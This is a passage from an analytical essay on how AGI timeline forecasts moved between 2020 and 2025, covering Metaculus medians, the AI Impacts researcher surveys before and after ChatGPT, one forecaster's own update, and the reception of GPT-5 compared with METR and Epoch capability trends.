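Nobody has run that experiment, but a public forecast that hundreds of people kept revising as new AI systems appeared is a partial substitute. Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast events and build a record of accuracy. Forecasters enter their probabilities directly instead of trading, as they would in a prediction market. For a question about a date, they spread probability over many years. Metaculus publishes a "community prediction", the median of these forecasts with extra weight on recent ones.

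In January 2020, the site opened a question about when the first artificial general intelligence would appear. The question survives as Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), in which the word "weakly" is a later addition. The original version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires one system to do four things:

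- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots that imitate people;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
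- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain, for example, its reasoning on an exam question, so four specialised programs sharing one interface would not count. Passing these tests is much easier than doing most cognitive work as well as people do. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, warned in April 2022 that the four tasks were already almost solved and that a system could pass them all without being able to automate all human work.

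Metaculus has a second, stricter question about AGI, which is easy to confuse with this one. It also requires a unified system, but the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner, assemble a model car from instructions and show expertise in many fields.

### Readings of the median

Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) reported on 12 April 2022 that the weak question's median had dropped to 2036. A reader named Greg Colbourn replied that the median had been 2032 in August 2020 and had climbed as high as 2047 by October 2021. The later medians come mainly from New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a blog post whose author kept adding the latest date. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the starting median as about 2050, when the question had only about 20 forecasters.

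| When | Median | Years away | Recent events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 | The question had just opened |
| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 | OpenAI's language model GPT-3 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 | Over a year without a comparable launch |
| Early spring 2022 | 2042 | 20 | None on the scale of GPT-3 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | 14 | Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2 |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 | 10 | The same three, two weeks on |
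| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | 7 | DeepMind's Gato |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | 5 | ChatGPT, nine days earlier |

These readings are scattered, so they miss any short swings in between, and some are better supported than others. Another of Leong's readers also remembered a forecast of 2032 in November 2020, and the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), put the 2020 forecast at 2033. Three people independently put the median at 2042 shortly before the April fall. The peak of 2047 comes from Colbourn alone, though it is consistent with Alexander's recollection that the forecast had been "drifting around the 2040s".

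All of these forecasts are for the weak question. According to The Decoder, the forecast for the strict question was mid-2057 around spring 2022, far from Leong's 2036. The strict forecast reached June 2036 at one point that July, so someone who says only that Metaculus predicted in 2022 that AGI would arrive by 2036 could mean either question.

### The climb after GPT-3

Forecasters overreact when they change a forecast more than the new information justifies. One sign of overreaction is a reversal, when the forecast later moves back towards where it was. The weak question's median fell 18 years in the months around GPT-3 and then rose 15 years in the next 14 months, which looks like a clear reversal. Colbourn wondered whether the median rose because forecasters were waiting for a GPT-4 that OpenAI had not announced.

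Part of the rise was the ordinary drift of a quiet period, which *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) defends as rational. On the rough assumption that the system is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, a median 12 years away stays 12 years away for as long as forecasters wait. Over 14 months, that drift would have moved the forecast date from August 2032 to October 2033, but the date slipped by about 15 years.

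Forecasters would therefore have needed to learn a lot from those months. In August 2020, the median forecast was August 2032, which meant a 50% chance of arrival within 12 years. Under the same assumption, the passage of time alone would have lowered the chance of arrival by August 2032 to about 47% by October 2021, but a median of 2047 implies only about 25%. The fall from 47% to 25% would be justified only if the events of the period were about 2.6 times as likely in a world where the system arrives after August 2032 as in one where it arrives before.

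A forecaster could have reached that ratio by believing in 2020 that the chance of another launch on the scale of GPT-3 within 14 months was 70% if the system was coming early and 22% if it was coming late. The chances of no such launch would then be 30% and 78%, so seeing none would favor a late arrival by a factor of 2.6 (78 ÷ 30), which is a large update to make from the absence of one product.

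The period was quiet only in that no launch drew as much attention as GPT-3. OpenAI released the first version of DALL-E, which draws pictures from descriptions, in January 2021. In a comment on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), the AI writer Gwern Branwen remembered 2021 as a year full of research that supported the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI systems keep improving as developers make them larger. Someone who followed that research would have had little reason to push the forecast date back that year.

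If either move was an overreaction, it was therefore more likely the rise to 2047. Later medians have also stayed much closer to 2032 than to 2047, though later forecasts, while better informed, could still be wrong.

Alexander found it odd that forecasters had halved the expected wait in April 2022, from about 20 years to about 10, in response to papers he thought no more important than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E. He could think of four or five developments as exciting in the past decade. If five such developments each halved a 20-year wait, and nothing lengthened it in between, the wait would shrink to 20 ÷ 32 years, or about seven and a half months. Forecasters cannot halve their timelines that often unless they expect to lengthen them again. But the April drop only returned the median to where it had been in 2020, so much of it may have been a correction of the earlier rise, prompted by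 the papers.

### New forecasters

A group's median forecast can also move because different people are answering, even if nobody changes their mind. The argument so far has not accounted for this composition effect. The economist Basil Halperin raised the possibility in a comment on Leong's post the day it appeared. He noted that the number of forecasters had risen 25% in a month, from 284 to 354, and asked whether the earlier forecasters had changed their predictions or the new ones just had shorter timelines.

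Metaculus ranked forecasters by when they had last updated, from the oldest to the newest, and gave the forecast in position *n* a weight proportional to e^√n. If none of the 284 earlier forecasters updated during the month, the 70 newcomers would hold about 87.5% of the total weight. In an ordinary, equally weighted median of all 354 forecasts, they would have limited influence.

Suppose, to simplify, that each forecast is a single date and that the 284 earlier forecasters all chose 2042 and never updated. Suppose also that 42 of the 70 newcomers chose 2032 and the other 28 chose 2042. The newcomers hold 87.5% of the weight, so the 42 hold 0.6 × 87.5% = 52.5%. Fewer than one forecaster in eight would then have moved the published median ten years earlier, to 2032. With equal weights, the median would have stayed at 2042.

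Metaculus has a good reason to give recent forecasts more weight, since many people forecast once and never return. The essay *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* describes how old forecasts can hold an average back while a few new forecasters each day slowly pull it towards the current view. But this weighting builds a recency effect into the published median, even if no individual forecaster has one. After a launch, the median mostly reflects the people the launch brought to the page.

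The example assumes that no earlier forecaster came back, which is certainly too extreme. Returning forecasters would have moved to the recent end of the ranking and reduced the newcomers' share. One forecaster, David Johnston, later described shortening his own timeline, so at least some of the 2022 fall came from people changing their minds.

Forecasters with good records also gave a date close to the crowd's. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) opened in July 2020 and concerned what the site's top forecasters would say two years later. The answer was June 2030. On 3 July 2022, the weak question's median was March 2029, 15 months before the top forecasters' date. Even if top forecasters set aside most of the newcomers' enthusiasm, their date was still far earlier than 2042. This comparison assumes that both questions concern the same kind of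 AGI. Their wording matches, but the question about top forecasters does not name the question it refers to.

When their question closed on 26 April, the 81 people who had forecast that answer expected it to be May 2035. The weak median had reached January 2032 five days earlier, and Gato had not yet appeared. They seem to have thought that the best forecasters would be less impressed by the April papers, or that the excitement would partly fade by July.

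A change in who was forecasting could equally explain the earlier rise. The question had about 20 forecasters in early 2020 and 284 by March 2022, so most of the later group joined after the start. People who seek out a new question about AGI may well expect AGI sooner than those who find it a year later. In that case, the median could have risen from 2032 to 2047 even if the quiet months led no forecaster to expect AGI later.

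### What forecasters learned from Gato

The papers of spring 2022 reported real advances. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers could have trained better models with the same computing power. Google's PaLM was a larger and more capable language model than GPT-3, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew much better pictures than its predecessor. But none of these systems combined language with playing games, as the weak question requires.

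DeepMind announced Gato on 12 May 2022 as a single neural network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It did none of this well enough to pass the Metaculus question's four tests, but it covered much of the required range. On the same day, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was already mocking Metaculus for a second fall in its forecast, which he later described as about as large as April's. The timing makes Gato a better explanation than a slow change of mood.

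In a discussion started by *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), Johnston explained why he had changed his own forecast. His main doubt had been whether anyone would try to combine language tasks and game playing in one system. If researchers never found the combination interesting, the question could stay open for years after they could meet its terms. Gato removed most of that doubt, and he moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026.

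This is a good reason for a large change, but it applies only to this question. If Johnston had thought that developers could build such a system by 2026 but would not do so until 2034, Gato could have convinced him that they would build it as soon as they could. His forecast would then have moved eight years earlier, even if he expected no single ability to arrive sooner. His reasoning would not justify an equally large change by someone who read the community median as a timeline for human-level AI.

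Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, doubted in the same discussion that Gato was news even for this question. He said it only joined components that DeepMind and others had published in the preceding years, so the Metaculus forecast should have moved earlier. On this view, forecasters had underreacted to each component and then caught up when they saw them working together. Johnston would presumably answer that his concern had always been whether anyone would assemble the components.

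Johnston also said he tends to "defer somewhat to the community". This is sensible for one forecaster, since others know things he doesn't, but when many do it at once, the crowd can overreact. Suppose the evidence justifies moving two years, and everyone then adds half of the crowd's latest move. The crowd moves by 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, or four years in total, twice what the evidence supports. Alexander called this an information cascade and worried about one in April, because many Metaculus forecasters read the forum LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had just published a despairing post about AI. Alexander thought the post contained little new information about timelines but affected people more strongly because of its emotional framing.

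*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* describes a similar habit in its author, who is likely to revise his forecast when a question reaches the front page, usually toward the crowd's. But deference cannot explain why Johnston moved to a date earlier than the crowd's. He had been at 2034 when the community was at 2042, and his forecast of 2026 was earlier than any community median recorded that year. At most, the fall in the community median removed a reason for him to hold back.

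One writer's forecast from those weeks outlasted the feeling that came with it, as did the conclusions of the professionals in Noy and Zhang's experiment. *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) responded to a single week of papers by appealing to the leaders of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. As quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022), the post gave a chance above 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. By 10 April its author had retracted the call for alarm as "rash and ill-conceived" and said it had expressed exasperation, but stood by the probability of roughly human-level AI.

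On the weak question, the median hardly moved back once the excitement over Gato passed, though it should have if forecasters had overreacted. It rose by ten weeks between 19 June and 3 July, from January to March 2029, and by 9 December it had fallen to October 2027. The New Savanna blogger doubted that ChatGPT, released at the end of November, had moved the median much.

In the discussion that Jotto999 had started, a commenter called artifex reported that the strict question's median was June 2036 in July 2022, July 2043 in September and March 2038 some time later. A rise of seven years in about two months is hard to attribute to new information, particularly when the weak question's median had barely moved. Forecasters may have treated Gato as evidence of abilities it did not test, then changed their minds. Gato was directly relevant to the weak question's requirement to combine language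 and games, but it showed little about the strict question's requirements to assemble a model car and have expertise in many fields. The strict question's median may also have been noisier, with a few recent forecasts able to shift it.

Artifex cited this noise to dispute the credit Yudkowsky claimed for having implied in April that the median would fall again within three years. Artifex argued that forecasts that swing by five years in either direction will almost certainly do so again within three years, so predicting one such fall takes no special insight.

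### A fall that may have begun in December

Gwern objected that the fall may have begun before the papers of spring 2022, where all of these explanations place its start. In a plot of the forecasts, he saw a steady rise through 2021 and a sudden turn around December, months before Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 or Gato. He could think of nothing that month that would have caused the turn.

The plot showed the strict question, so his observation may not hold for the weak one. But the readings of the weak question hint at the same pattern. They fell from 2047 in October 2021 to 2042 just before the April papers, during what should still have been a quiet period. That five-year drop is almost as large as the six-year drop that Leong called massive. If the turn came in December, the papers accelerated a fall that had already begun, and some of the change that people credited to them had another cause.

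Two readings cannot establish a turning point, however. Colbourn gave 2047 as the highest value he had seen, and a noisy series usually falls back from its highest value even without a particular cause. Another commenter, dsj, answered Gwern that the strict question was too noisy to pin the turn to a month, and that some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than some made in late 2021. Dsj also suggested that the turn might have come about because researchers had begun to notice, around that time, that language models solve more problems when they write out their reasoning step by step. Few people outside the field would have heard of this, so if it did move the median, forecasters were responding to something much less vivid than a launch.

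### The individual forecasts that would decide it

Metaculus needs the time of every forecast to calculate its weights, so it should be possible to separate these explanations by tracking individual forecasters. The simplest check would be to take everyone who had forecast before the end of March 2022, weight them equally, and compare their median then with their median after Gato. If it fell from about 2042 to about 2030, the composition effect explains very little, but if it stayed near 2042, the effect explains almost everything. The same comparison for those who had forecast by August 2020 would show whether the quiet period discouraged them or whether more sceptical people joined.

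An analyst could test for overreaction by checking whether the people who shortened their timelines most in April and May lengthened them most by September. Some would drift back anyway, because an unusually large move is partly chance, so the analyst would need to compare them with people who made equally large moves in months without a launch. The timing of each forecast would help identify deference to other forecasters. Someone who moved within hours of the Gato announcement was probably responding to Gato, while someone who moved a week later, to exactly where the median had settled, was more likely following the crowd.

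Forecasts from people who answered both questions would be especially informative. If these people reasoned as Johnston did about combining language and games, Gato should have shortened their timelines on the weak question more than on the strict one, unless they had the same doubt about the strict question's requirement for a unified system. If both timelines shortened equally, that would suggest they had generalised from Gato to abilities it had not shown.

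The question was still open in July 2026, according to Metaculus, so nobody can yet score these forecasts against an arrival date. Even when that date is known, a single outcome will be limited evidence of how well the forecasters reasoned. An arrival in 2032 would make the forecasters of August 2020 look farsighted, but they could have reached that date by overreacting to GPT-3.

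## Expert surveys before and after ChatGPT

A survey avoids some of the difficulties of a forecasting site because its organisers choose whom to invite, repeat the same questions and count every answer equally. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers a few months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and again about ten months after the launch. Between the two surveys, the researchers' forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

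Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report both surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). From June to August 2022, they surveyed people who had published in the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded. In October 2023, they included people who had published at four other venues as well. They contacted about 20,000 people for this second survey, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, and 2,778 took part.

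The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. Respondents estimated when such machines would be feasible, not when they would be adopted, assuming that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Half gave the number of years until the chance of arrival would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The headline year is when the average probability reaches 50%.

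Other respondents forecast when "full automation of labour" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table includes AI Impacts' original survey from 2016 and its latest, from December 2024.

| Survey | Answers analysed | Machine intelligence, 50% | Full automation, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Mid-2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
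| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, though 28 of those years only reversed a move to later dates since 2016. In both years, Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay for school. Expected dates moved earlier for 21 milestones and later for 11, and the average shift was one year.

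The shifts of 1, 13 and 48 years are nearly equal as shares of the time remaining. The wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for full automation from 142 to 93, both drops of 35%. The milestones were about six years away on average in 2022, going by the dates in Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Fifteen months later, with the expected date a year earlier, a six-year wait would have shrunk to less than four. This last comparison is rough because Alexander uses medians, but all three changes are about what one would expect if researchers had decided that AI was progressing one and a half times as fast as they had thought.

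### Answers made up on the spot

The dates themselves are not very reliable. An AI that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the 2023 survey's questions about tasks and jobs produced dates 69 years apart. The form of the question also mattered. Respondents asked to name years put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combined the answers about tasks and jobs, used medians instead of averages, and got 2073 from the same survey. Individuals also disagreed widely. Among those who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, but 15% said seven years or less and 15% said fifty or more.

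Because AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical, these problems affect the level of the forecast much more than the change between surveys. Even the more cautious form of the question produced a forecast of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years from both forms combined in 2022. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who named years and found that one so large was very unlikely to arise by chance (p = .0001).

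The sensitivity to wording suggests how the change could have come about. Alexander thinks many respondents had never considered the question in these terms, since they worked on things like computer vision or robot arms, and so they formed an opinion as they answered. Only about one in ten told AI Impacts that they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Someone answering in a minute or two has to use whatever comes to mind, and in October 2023 that was very likely ChatGPT. The availability heuristic could therefore have strongly affected this survey, even though the respondents were experts.

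### Why the 2022 forecasts were too slow

Easily recalled evidence can still be good evidence, and the researchers surveyed in 2022 had plenty to correct, since some of the milestones they forecast had already been met. An AI system called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but respondents expected play at that level in 2027. They also expected AI to write simple sorting programs and group unfamiliar objects into classes in 2025, though it had done both in 2021.

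These might have been trick questions, as Alexander points out, since nobody expects a survey about the future to ask about things that have already happened. But his judges decided that ChatGPT, released less than four months after the survey closed, met five milestones that had not been met when it closed. The researchers had expected those milestones to take between four and ten years.

Alexander counts nine milestones that came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none that came later. But none could have been late when he wrote, because every expected date was in 2024 or later. His stronger evidence is that eight of the nine came before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance of happening. If those probabilities had been sound, at most about three of the 32 milestones should have come that early.

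The researchers seem to have kept pushing the milestones back. In 2016 they expected AI to write a good school essay by 2023, which was about right, but in 2022 they expected it by 2025. Over those six years, the typical milestone slipped by three years. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something moderately hard, and give the same number whenever anyone asks. That habit would make the predicted dates too late in any period of steady progress, though a launch that everybody noticed could have broken it.

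It is less clear how much the milestones whose timing researchers misjudged should change a forecast for every human task. The five that ChatGPT met mostly involved answering questions and writing, whereas high-level machine intelligence also requires surgery and laundry. The order in which researchers expected the milestones to be reached had almost no relation to the actual order (a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2). That poor record was a reason for wider uncertainty about everything on the list. Since the known errors were all dates that were too late, it was also a reason for somewhat earlier forecasts, but it doesn't justify a shift of 13 years.

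Grace and colleagues offer a rough check on the headline forecast. They asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance during their time in it, and projected that pace forward. The median result in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years from direct questions. The headline forecast was therefore broadly consistent with what researchers reported about their own work, although the median reflects a typical area, and machines could do everything only once the last area reached human level.

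### Everything else that happened in between

ChatGPT's release was one of several events in what AI Impacts called "an eventful fourteen months". OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023. That month, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and in May many leading researchers signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Governments began to discuss regulation, and newspapers covered all of these events. The surveys cannot distinguish respondents who used GPT-4 every day from those who read about it.

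The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, fell from 48% to 38%. This is some evidence that they did not simply absorb the mood of the news, because if the letters had swayed them, they should have become more worried. However, respondents may have concluded from the letters that powerful AI was near without concluding that it was dangerous.

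The two surveys also questioned mostly different people, so part of the shift could come from a change in who responded. Widening the survey from two venues to six probably contributed little, because researchers from the added venues held similar views to the rest. But the mix of respondents could have changed in other ways, such as where they took their first degree. Those who took it in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than those who took it in North America. Statistical significance doesn't rule out this explanation, because it accounts for chance in sampling but not for changes in the population being sampled.

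The best remedy is to question the same people twice. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues did this for an earlier and quieter interval in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). In 2019 they recontacted the 352 respondents from 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. This group's forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. A fresh sample of 289 researchers gave 2060, against 2058 for the whole 2016 survey when analysed in the same way. The new sample was given a somewhat easier definition, covering 90% of economically relevant tasks, so the last two dates are not strictly comparable.

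The panel's 14-year delay is about as large as the well-known shift of 2023, but it was not statistically significant. With 49 people who disagree this much, a change of that size can easily be chance. The 2019 results show that researchers can expect AI to do particular tasks sooner without expecting human-level machines sooner. Those in the new sample expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, 25 years earlier than the 2016 respondents had, while their date for human-level machines hardly changed. In 2023, the dates for particular tasks and for human-level machines moved together.

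No comparable panel spans ChatGPT's launch. By Alexander's count, about 45 of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016, so a similar group may have answered both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It would probably be too small to support strong conclusions.

### The forecast that kept moving

The researchers' forecasts moved earlier again after 2023. If the researchers had overreacted that year, their forecasts should have drifted back. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, describes the survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 2042, five years earlier than before, and the date for full automation was 2098, 18 years earlier.

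A passing mood is now a poor explanation for the earlier forecasts. Noy and Zhang's participants lost their extra excitement about AI within two weeks of first using ChatGPT, whereas AI Impacts surveyed experts ten months after the launch and found an even earlier forecast date 14 months after that. If anything, the two moves in the same direction hint that forecasters were updating too slowly, though two moves are far too few to establish a pattern.

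These numbers could still include an overreaction. Suppose the evidence in October 2023 justified a forecast of 2052, and a further year of progress justified 2042. Researchers who moved to 2047 and then to 2042 would have overreacted by five years at first, but the evidence would have caught up before the next survey. Frequent launches could also keep researchers' excitement from fading. The absence of a reversal is therefore strong evidence that overreaction doesn't explain most of the 13-year shift, but almost no evidence against a smaller overreaction.

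The sample also changed again. Of the 19,874 people invited in 2024, about 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the responses. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. The heads of these companies expect much faster progress than the typical expert does. If their researchers do too, under-representing them made the 2024 date later than it should have been, so it cannot explain why the date was earlier than before.

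### How using ChatGPT corrected one forecaster

The surveys show what thousands of researchers answered but not why. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, published the reasons for his own forecast in *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), within two weeks of ChatGPT's launch. In April of that year he had offered to bet against people with short timelines. By December his median forecast for transformative AI was 2047. He defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% in a year, or that has a comparably significant effect.

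Barnett changed his mind because he no longer believed that language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning, in which every step needs a real inference and one slip can ruin the answer. Using several models, including ChatGPT, had persuaded him that such reasoning was no harder for them than tasks they already did well, such as summarising a document. He did not think that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had major new capabilities, and he wrote that the change reflected "my own prior state of ignorance".

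The strongest case for letting an encounter move a forecast a long way is that it can teach people what the technology could already do. For people who already knew, a product that adds little to the technology should change their forecasts little, but critics of hype often extend this argument to everyone. For example, someone might be 70% sure that long reasoning is a serious barrier for language models, and give transformative AI by 2047 a 20% chance if it is and a 60% chance if it isn't. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32%. She then sees a model reason coherently, which she considers six times as likely if there is no such barrier. Her confidence in the barrier falls from 70% to 28%, and her probability of transformative AI by 2047 rises 17 points to 0.28 × 20 + 0.72 × 60 = 49%, even though the technology hasn't advanced.

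A correction like this should happen only once. She has already given up most of her belief in the barrier, so she has little left to learn from the next model that reasons coherently, however much it impresses her. If every launch moved her another 17 points, ignorance would no longer justify the shifts.

This also means that the same encounter should affect people differently. One reader of Barnett's post, whose median already lay between 2032 and 2042, concluded from ChatGPT that AI was riskier than he had thought but did not change his timeline. Another doubted that the capabilities were old. When he had tried a puzzle about two people who throw rocks at the same window, an earlier GPT-3 model got such questions wrong about half the time, while ChatGPT could answer them. Someone who later gave two puzzles of this kind to several models found that the older ones did as well as a newer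 one sold under ChatGPT's name, though he tried each only twice. If the capabilities were new, Barnett had learned about the pace of progress as well as his own mistake, and had even more reason to revise his timeline.

His account has weaknesses as evidence. He wrote it soon after the launch, and ChatGPT was one influence among several. He had built a forecasting model with a median of 2037, had come to expect companies to spend far more on training, and now expected regulation to cause shorter delays. He also gave weight to almost everyone else shortening their timelines, after allowing for a bandwagon effect. ChatGPT had presumably influenced some of them too, so he risked counting the same evidence twice. Part of what persuaded him was a stream of impressive examples on Twitter, where people seldom post dull ones.

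Even before ChatGPT, Barnett had evidence that his timelines were too long. Another of his own models had forecast human-level language models by 2030, and he wrote that he should perhaps have trusted it. He hadn't, partly because of his own experience with GPT-3. In the comments he explained that he had never been good at finding the right prompt, and that the dialogue he got was often incoherent or superficial. He had taken this as evidence about the model, but much of it reflected his skill in using it.

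## GPT-5 and the lengthening of forecasts in 2025

Barnett and most of the surveyed researchers had moved their forecasts earlier, but during 2025 many people who follow AI moved theirs later, often citing a disappointing launch. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and within weeks newspapers were asking whether AI progress had stopped, although the model's measured abilities were close to existing trends. Some forecasters also lengthened their timelines that summer for quantitative reasons, which should be assessed separately from the public's disappointment.

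### What people had been led to expect

Confidence that AGI was near had been high the previous winter. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before answering. It announced a much stronger successor, o3, that December and released it in April 2025. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, these models convinced many people inside and outside the industry that AGI was near. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away.

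*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from that spring, describes AI systems that take over AI research in 2027 and then improve themselves faster and faster. Its writers expected an AI system that codes better than any human to arrive about a year and a half later than it does in the story. Readers who adopted the story as their own central forecast therefore expected faster progress than its writers did.

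People had also waited a long time for GPT-5. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts how Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap in February 2025, then delayed GPT-5 again in April and released o3 in the meantime. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) observed that company leaders kept raising their promises during the wait, which made a modest product more disappointing.

### A launch that went wrong

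GPT-5 was a family of models behind a router, a program that examines each request and selects a version to answer it. VentureBeat lists four versions, with an optional "thinking" mode for harder questions. On launch day, part of the router stopped working for several hours. Altman admitted the next day, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. The launch broadcast also included misdrawn charts of the model's performance.

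OpenAI withdrew its older models when it launched GPT-5. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back one of them, GPT-4o, and a user quoted by Fortune (2025) compared the change to losing "a piece of stability, solace, and love". OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days.

None of this should have changed AGI forecasts much. A router is about as likely to break whether AGI is near or far, so the failure is almost no evidence either way. The petition showed that people had grown attached to a chatbot's manner. But many people formed their opinion of GPT-5 in those first days, and any elementary mistakes it made would have strongly affected that opinion, since people tend to see failures on easy tasks as signs of general weakness.

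Reviewers who looked past the faults also considered GPT-5 a modest advance. The forecaster Peter Wildeford noted in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* that it roughly matched its rivals on PhD-level science questions and failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. Its gain in advanced mathematics was in line with the trend. Axios wrote that GPT-5 was at its best in coding, which produces fewer viral examples than OpenAI's recent image generator had.

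The press drew a much larger conclusion, that AI progress in general might be slowing. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* (2025), by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, collected the headlines. *New Scientist* reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested slowing progress, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) described technology leaders backing away from the term "AGI", which they had used freely in the spring. Altman now called it "not a super-useful term".

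Some of the people who seemed to change their minds after GPT-5 already held the view they expressed. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worried that officials in Washington were using GPT-5 to dismiss AGI. But he pointed out that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had been making the same case since he joined the administration. The launch gave people like Sacks another argument without changing their opinion, so the headlines are a poor guide to how many forecasts moved.

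### GPT-5 beside the trends

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The tasks mostly involve software. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, so researchers can compare models released years apart.

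| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | o3 (April 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon, first estimate | 5.4 minutes | 1.6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| METR time horizon, revised January 2026 | 3.5 minutes | 2.0 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 126.2 | 147.1 | 150.0 |

At the time, METR compared new models with a long-run trend, in which the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and a more recent trend, in which it doubled every four. Extrapolating from o3's 94 minutes to the day GPT-5 came out gives 136 minutes on the slower trend and 179 on the faster one. METR's first estimate for GPT-5 was about 137 minutes, almost exactly on the long-run trend and below the faster one, but its interval of 68 to 281 minutes was too wide to distinguish between the two. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) suggested that recent progress might have been faster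 than the long-term trend.

GPT-5 scored only 2.9 points higher than o3 on the Epoch index, largely because o3 had itself been such a big improvement. The gain works out to about 9.5 points a year, which looks like a slowdown compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives as the trend since the first reasoning models. But a line that starts at the score of o1-mini, the best of those first models, and rises 14 points a year reaches about 145 on o3's release date and 149 on GPT-5's. Both models scored above the line, o3 by about two points and GPT-5 by slightly less than one.

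In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and o3's by 29%. This shortened the estimated doubling time between the two models from about 200 days to about 137, much closer to the fast trend. So even forecasters who ignored the mood and relied on METR's numbers in August 2025 were using data that probably understated the pace.

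### The name and the comparison point

Because of the name "GPT-5", people might have expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but regular users compared the new model with o3, which had come out only 113 days earlier. GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3. If time horizons double steadily every seven months, they grow 29-fold in 34 months but only 1.4-fold in 113 days.

Epoch AI found that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. Lovely took similar figures as a sign of a relative slowdown, though he noted that GPT-5 had taken five months less to arrive. Because of that shorter gap, the growth rate rose slightly, from a doubling every 6.6 months (36-fold in 34 months) to one every 6.2 months (25-fold in 29 months).

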